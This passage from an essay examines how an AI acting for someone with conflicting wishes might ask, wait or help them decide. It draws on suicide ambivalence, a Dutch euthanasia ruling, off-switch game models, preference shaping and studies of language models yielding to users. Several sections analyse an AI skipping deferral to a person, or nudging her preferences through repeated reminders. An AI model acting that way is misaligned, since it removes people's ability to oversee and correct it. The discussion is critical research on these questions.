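Many people who think about suicide want both to die and to live. Ventham and Coninx argue that this ambivalence isn't in itself a sign that someone is irrational or can't govern their own life. Intrusive intervention therefore needs some other justification, such as facts about the desire to die. This supports part of the case for holding back, since nobody gains the right to take over a person's decisions just because that person is divided.

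But in Ventham and Coninx's account, a helper takes a side while the person is still divided. Someone can move quickly from uncertainty to feeling sure that death is the only solution. If a helper can restore some doubt, the person has time to see that their situation may change and that there are other ways forward. The helper then tries to guide them towards choosing life, whether or not they become wholehearted about it.

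The reasons for doing so are the person's welfare, the urgency of the danger and the permanence of death. Ventham and Coninx also cite research suggesting that the wish to live and the wish to die aren't simply opposite ends of one scale. For example, patients whose wish to live is at least as strong as their wish to die are less likely to die by suicide. This finding helps predict behavior, but it doesn't show that the wish to live has more authority, so an AI would need a further reason to give it priority.

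This is a warning for the rival argument too, because people have to resolve their ambivalence using their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Research has found a weak to moderate link between suicidal behaviour and seeing oneself as a burden. Someone with this belief who asks what would be best for everyone may conclude that they should die, even though living might be best for them and for others. The woman who has had a stroke could be making the same mistake about her daughter.

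Someone in a suicidal crisis may have false beliefs or be unable to imagine other options, and time gives them a chance to gain knowledge and perspective. An idealized self already has both, because extrapolation is supposed to correct such mistakes. Delaying a decision is therefore a good response to an actual person's crisis, but a much weaker response to a conflict that would remain after full information and long reflection.

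### The Dutch euthanasia ruling

In a case that reached the Dutch Supreme Court, what a woman had written conflicted with what she later said. The woman, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel, had seen her mother spend 12 years in an institution with dementia. After her own diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she signed a directive with a clause asking for euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed the opening of this clause to ask for euthanasia when she deemed the time right, but she kept the statement that she definitely didn't want to live in an institution for people with dementia.

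In March 2016, when her husband could no longer look after her, she moved into a nursing home against her will. She cried often, searched the corridors for him at night and no longer recognized herself in a mirror. She told the staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But the nursing home's geriatrician asked her about it three times, and she never said yes. Buijsen reports in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that she gave answers such as "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet".

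The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and the family, then ended Mrs Cornel's life without telling her what was about to happen. She first put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee. During the injection Mrs Cornel began to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug. The geriatrician thought the movement was a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

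A regional review committee decided that the two versions of the clause were incompatible and that, because death is irreversible, the geriatrician should have erred on the side of caution. The committee's reasoning is close to the argument for holding back, but it relied on irreversibility as well as conflict. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. A criminal court acquitted the geriatrician in the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 euthanasia law. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had to choose the moment herself, her directive would have no purpose.

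In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and set aside the warning. It held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express their will because of advanced dementia. The request must cover that situation, and the doctor may consider the patient's circumstances as well as the wording when interpreting it. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Even then, the patient's behaviour or words may rule out euthanasia by showing that their condition isn't the one described in the request.

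The review committees then revised their code to explain how doctors should treat a patient's later statements. Under the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, patients can withdraw the request while they can still form and express a will. After they lose that capacity they can't, but what they say and do still counts as evidence of their condition and suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) conclude in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that patients who seem happy or content can't qualify for euthanasia.

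The Court took Mrs Cornel's written request as what she wanted and used her later behaviour to test whether the request applied. It also required suffering, so a wish alone wasn't enough. It didn't require doctors to hold back whenever a patient's statements conflict, or to compare the strength of the patient's wishes. Dutch doctors may always refuse to perform euthanasia, so acting and not acting are still treated differently. But if the geriatrician had refused, Mrs Cornel would have gone on living in a nursing home, and she had written that she definitely didn't want that.

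In the year before she died, she often said at home that she wanted to die, but always added "not now". During that year she probably lost the capacity to decide about euthanasia. Respecting each "not now" was reasonable, but waiting used up the time in which she could have given a clear answer.

Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court for never mentioning fundamental rights, although the European Convention on Human Rights protects both life and private life, and the official who brought the appeal had raised such rights repeatedly. He accepts that the Court may have interpreted the law correctly but thinks it didn't show this. He also thinks the Court misunderstood disciplinary law, because a doctor can fall short of professional standards without committing a crime. He questions whether a competent doctor would end a patient's life without trying to tell the patient first.

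Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling, though they admit some sympathy with the feeling that killing a conscious person who doesn't know what is happening "smacks of murder". They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between critical interests, which come from the values by which people judge their lives, and experiential interests, which lie in having pleasant experiences. They argue that Mrs Cornel's critical interests survived her loss of the ability to think about them. Since she was also suffering badly, both kinds of interest supported euthanasia. They concede that a contented patient with the same directive would leave doctors with a painful dilemma.

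Many experts would give later expressions more authority. de Boer, Coers and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, asked a panel whether a wish to live, however inarticulate, should take precedence over a written directive. Overall, 82 percent agreed, including all the medical experts but only 57 percent of the legal ones. Supporters mentioned that death is irreversible. One legal expert objected that when a patient's behaviour is inconsistent, it is unbalanced to take signs of a wish to live more seriously than the wish to die. This objection directly challenges the asymmetry, although irreversibility is a good answer if the patient isn't suffering badly.

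Doctors remain cautious in practice. According to *No (true) right to die*, six Dutch patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a directive in 2022, compared with 282 patients with dementia who could still ask for it. For *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in 14 cases, half of which ended in euthanasia. Participants thought euthanasia was unjustifiable when they couldn't reconcile the patient's written wishes, present expressions and visible suffering. One doctor said that if a patient told him "not after all" even once, he would need to hear the patient repeat the wish to die, even if nurses heard it 20 times a day.

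Mrs Cornel made her directive before she lost much of her understanding, and her conflicting statements came afterwards. The Court could therefore give the directive a status that the later statements lacked. An AI couldn't choose in this way between the idealized wishes of the woman who has had a stroke, because she would hold both at once, with full knowledge and understanding.

An AI extrapolating Mrs Cornel's wishes would first have to choose how to do it. It could ask what she would want if she regained the abilities she had lost, which would probably favour the values in her directive. Or it could ask what would matter to her as she had become, which might give more weight to her "not now". That choice might settle the conflict before the AI had weighed either wish.

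## Asking, waiting and helping the person decide

Mrs Cornel could have told her doctors which of her wishes should count before she lost the capacity to decide. An AI acting for someone who can still talk can ask, wait with a plan to act later, keep options open, or help the person think the matter through. Suppose the woman who has had a stroke recovers enough to talk and is torn between staying at home and moving in with her daughter.

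### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. Researchers now call this an assistance game. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or propose the act and let the person allow or stop it. If the person always judges correctly, proposing the act is never worse than the other two choices, because she will stop it only when it would be bad for her.

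People make mistakes, though. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave the person a fixed probability of answering correctly. Suppose the AI is thinking of arranging the woman's move. It believes there is a probability of 0.6 that the move would be worth +1 to her and a probability of 0.4 that it would be worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

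0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If the AI asks, she can end up moving in two ways. The move may be good for her and she correctly says yes, or it may be bad for her and she says yes by mistake. If she answers correctly with probability p, asking is worth

0.6 × p − 0.4 × (1 − p) = p − 0.4

So asking beats acting only if p is greater than 0.6:

| Chance that she answers correctly | Value of asking | Value of acting at once |
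|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, an AI that is inclined to act should ask the person only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. For example, an AI that was 90 percent sure an action was good would ask only someone who was right more than 90 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

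### When there may be no right answer

In this model, a less consistent person gives the AI less reason to ask. Wängberg and colleagues list inconsistent preferences among the causes of wrong answers, and say that any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of choosing the worse option. If the woman said yes to the move half the time, an AI might set p at 0.5 and move her without asking.

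The model assumes that the move is worth either +1 or −1 to her and that she knows which, so her answers can be right or wrong. But if she is ambivalent, the move may have no such value to her. Her changing answers would then be accurate reports of a divided will, and it would make no sense to ask how often they were correct. The AI's estimate of 0.6 would have the same problem, since it is also an estimate of a settled value.

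The version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fits her even less well in one respect, because it assumes that people make more mistakes when little is at stake. That is plausible for slips, but someone torn between two things she loves may waver most when the stakes are highest. Some of her wavering could still be error. If she says yes when rested and no when exhausted, the AI should probably ask her again after she has slept.

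In the model, her answer also counts only as evidence about what is good for her. But her answer can also give the AI permission, just as a competent patient's choice has authority even if the patient is torn. And if Ruth Chang is right that people can create reasons by committing themselves, she might create a reason to move by answering. An AI that could predict her answer with 90 percent accuracy would still not have her permission, and she would not yet have committed herself.

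It may help to ask the woman how she wants to decide, because she could be torn about moving and still be clear about that. She might want to try her daughter's house for a month, let her daughter make the final decision, or take her time without anyone pressing her. Any of these answers would give the AI something to act on without requiring her to rank the two homes.

### An AI that allows for unranked options

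*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) rebuilds the assistance game for people who can't rank some options. It assumes that the person is rational but has several utility functions, such as one for independence and one for company, and that the AI learns them from her choices. When she must choose between options that trade one good for the other, she combines the functions using weights that vary slightly each time.

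Suppose, as before, that home scores 7 for independence and 3 for company, while her daughter's house scores 4 and 7. If she gives independence half the weight on Monday, her daughter's house scores higher, 5.5 to 5. If she gives it 65 percent on Tuesday, home scores higher, 5.6 to 5.05. Her answer has changed, though she made no mistake about either place.

An AI that expects one utility function will treat the change as an error. The paper proves that, if the weights vary only a little, such a person looks to the AI much like someone with one utility function who makes random errors. It also proves that if the person makes errors and the AI has no uncertainty about her utilities, deferring to her is never the AI's best choice. So an AI could stop consulting a perfectly rational person because its designers gave her no way to say "I can't rank these". In 1,000 simulations of the simpler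 game with one utility function, an AI that kept only one best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

The proposed remedy is to let people leave options unranked and to have the AI keep the separate scores instead of adding them up. One option then beats another only under a rule that respects every score. The paper proves that, with this change, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning no other choice is clearly better. If the person makes errors, the result depends on how uncertain the AI is and on the details of the case.

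However, "never dominated" is weaker than "best". Suppose the AI already knows the woman's scores and considers moving her. The paper assumes that a person who is asked about a new option keeps what she has unless the new one is better. Asking her would therefore leave her at home, with scores of 7 and 3, while moving her without asking would give her scores of 4 and 7. Neither result is better on both scores, so the theorem is no reason for the AI to prefer asking.

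When the options are unranked, the AI in the paper remains undecided and takes no action. That may be sensible, but the proof that deferring is undominated doesn't imply it. Taking no action also leaves the woman at home, so the proposal has the same difficulty as holding back.

The paper also acknowledges the objection that its guarantees fail if the AI and the person have different beliefs about the world. With extrapolated volition, their beliefs will normally differ, because the AI is supposed to know more than the person. If the woman refuses to move because she doesn't know that her daughter has built a ground-floor bedroom, her answer reflects a gap in her knowledge as well as a preference. The AI should tell her about the bedroom before it asks.

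### Questions that create preferences

Asking people what they want can change their preferences, and so can giving them information. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on how people form preferences and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention". For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Their answers also depend on the order of the questions and on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

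An AI could ask the woman whether she would like to live with her daughter, or whether she would be willing to give up her home. Someone with a firm wish would probably give consistent answers to both questions. If the woman is torn, her answer might depend on which of her wishes the question brings to mind.

Her first answer could also affect the later ones. People often value an option more after choosing it, and value the rejected one less. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the woman said yes to living with her daughter and then came to like the idea more, her later answers would be more consistent. The AI might conclude that she had wanted to move all along, even though its question had helped create that preference. It is similarly hard to interpret the responses of participants in Sim and colleagues' study who changed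 their minds about resuscitation after an AI disagreed with them. The AI may have reminded them of something they cared about, or just talked them into changing their answer.

An AI can ask the question in both forms, leave some time between them, and treat a change of answer as a sign of conflict. This won't necessarily uncover what the woman wanted before anyone asked, because she may have had no preference then. But people often find out what they want by talking to a friend, and a preference that began in a conversation can still have value. If she considers both descriptions before deciding, she has at least seen what she would gain and lose. It is more worrying if she decides after hearing only one.

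### Waiting and watching

An AI could ask fewer questions and learn from what the woman does. It then needs to know which of her actions would count as an answer and what it will do if a deadline comes first. It also needs to infer cautiously, because people's behaviour doesn't always show what they want on reflection.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models this problem from the user's side. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The user's reflective side decides whether to play what the algorithm recommends, and an impulsive side decides how long to keep listening. The algorithm is designed to maximize listening time, which favors recommending the singer. The user can steer it only by refusing the singer often enough that recommending calm music yields more listening time.

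Refusing has a cost, because the user would have enjoyed the singer too. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to the user and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. Suppose also that a single refusal is enough to show the algorithm what the user wants. The user gives up 8 now and gains 2 on each later recommendation. After five recommendations the user breaks even, with 0 + 4 × 10 = 40 from refusing and 5 × 8 = 40 from accepting. Shirali's general result is

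critical horizon = value of the better option / (value of the better option − value of the tempting one)

which here is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. Users who look further ahead than this will steer the algorithm. Those who don't will accept the singer every time and end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. The threshold matters when other users have made the tempting option the default. If there are enough people who want calm music, they can steer the algorithm without looking so far ahead.

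Steering becomes harder as the two options get closer in value. If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier. If the click lowers the user's payoff by 1 and the singer keeps the user listening twice as long as calm music does, the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

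Shirali's results are mathematical. They assume that users know how much they value each option and that the reflective side is right. The user at work is therefore like Frankfurt's smoker, who has already taken a side against a craving. The model can also describe someone who wants calm music in the afternoon and the singer in the evening, by treating them as a different type of user in each session. But someone who is torn at one moment between working and enjoying the singer has no single goal to steer the algorithm towards.

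An AI watching the woman should give her an easy way to correct its inferences. If she spends every evening on the phone to her daughter, she may want to live with her daughter, or she may be content with the calls. She shouldn't have to stop calling her daughter just to show the AI that she wants to stay at home.

### Supporting coherence or shaping the person

If AI systems will influence people's preferences anyway, perhaps designers should decide what kinds of influence to allow, as *Constructive Alignment* aims to do. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They propose a constraint called inner coherence, which requires these layers to support each other. For example, someone may earn money to support a family but work so much that the job harms family life. Kanwal and Tran suggest this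 person may need to revise the goal of earning more so that it serves the deeper commitment to family again.

To apply the constraint, an AI would measure the disagreement between the layers at each time, D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. It would reduce the weight of later disagreement by a factor γ, if appropriate, and keep the total below a limit ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of disagreement the AI may induce, but the formula also counts disagreement that already existed. Suppose the woman's layers disagree by 0.5 every month, later months count fully, and the limit for a year is 3. If the AI leaves her alone, the total will be 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is over the limit. To comply, the AI would have to halve her conflict, whether or not she wanted its help. Designers could avoid this by counting only the disagreement that the AI adds.

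The measure could also miss her conflict altogether. It compares one layer with another, but her love of independence and her love of her daughter may both belong to the same layer, or to every layer.

Even where the measure works, an AI could improve the score in very different ways. It could find the woman a flat near her daughter, or correct a mistake about how often her daughter would be home. Or it could keep reminding her of her loneliest evenings until she stopped caring about her independence. Kanwal and Tran also require the person to endorse the outcome afterwards, but this may not rule out the reminders, because she would be judging the outcome after they had changed her.

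Another constraint limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. The baseline could be how those preferences would have changed with an AI that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, with a human tutor. This would rule out a long campaign of reminders. It would protect someone who is evenly divided less, since a very small push could decide the matter.

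Kanwal and Tran also want the AI not to increase factual errors that affect a person's preferences, and to preserve the person's options when its estimates of those preferences are uncertain or internally conflicted. Preserving options suits the woman well while both homes are still available, but it can conflict with inner coherence, because keeping both options open may also keep her torn. Kanwal and Tran don't say which constraint should take priority, and they leave the measures and limits for later research. They reject a stricter rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Their reason is that inaction always passes that test, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing.

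Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about changing their behaviour, shows that helping someone decide can favour one outcome. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) describes resolving ambivalence as one of the method's core goals. The counsellor isn't supposed to be directive, yet success means that the client talks more about changing than about staying the same. On a five-point scale for such counselling in *MIThinker* (2026), the top mark goes to a counsellor who consistently tries to weaken the client's case for the status quo. A language-model counsellor in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) helps people who are ambivalent about their diet notice how their eating conflicts with their values, because the discomfort may motivate them to change. So a counsellor may temporarily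 increase inner conflict to resolve it in favour of change.

That seems reasonable for smokers, most of whom would be better off quitting. For the woman, the status quo is living in her own home, and a counsellor with a top score on the scale would be talking her out of it. One way to tell support from shaping is to ask whether the AI would have helped her the same way, and counted it as an equal success, if she had chosen the other home. Another is to ask whether she would stand by her choice after learning exactly how the AI had helped. Armstrong's idea of subtly steering people towards the AI's synthesis of their preferences would fail the first test and probably the second.

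### How language models respond to conflicting wishes

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested what happens when a user's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. They built 250 scenarios on subjects such as health and money. In one, a person wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme workouts to gradual training. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B began by supporting the long-term goal. A second copy played the user and argued for the immediate preference over ten rounds. The first copy could keep its position or reconsider. Another model judged which side the first copy favoured in each reply.

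The odds that the adviser would side with the immediate preference rose by about 42 percent with each round of conversation. Giving the adviser a description of the user's personality and circumstances made no clear difference. But when the simulated user also argued from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments.

An AI that helps someone deliberate should keep considering both of the person's conflicting wishes, even when the person has been voicing only one. On this evidence, a model may fail to do so, although the test used simulated users and a single model, and newer models may keep considering the long-term goal for longer. The scenarios also stipulate that this goal is the user's genuine objective. A real person might have changed their mind, in which case giving way could be the right response.

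Knowing more about the user can also make a model less compliant. In a separate test, Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a description of the user. A judge compared the two replies to each request and found the personalized one more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 percent of cases (50 percent would have meant no difference). A less accepting reply could help a divided person, who may have framed the choice too narrowly. The woman might be asking whether to give up her home when she could rent it out for a year.

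In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether models notice that a request needs something other than a direct answer. They gave four models 91 prompts involving clashing objectives, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well, for example by recognizing the conflict or asking for what was missing. Including partial successes, the figure was 27.2 percent. Bao and colleagues present this as a pilot, not a general measure of the models, and the prompts weren't about one person's divided wishes. But an AI that answers unclear requests too readily may do the same when a person is unclear about what they want.
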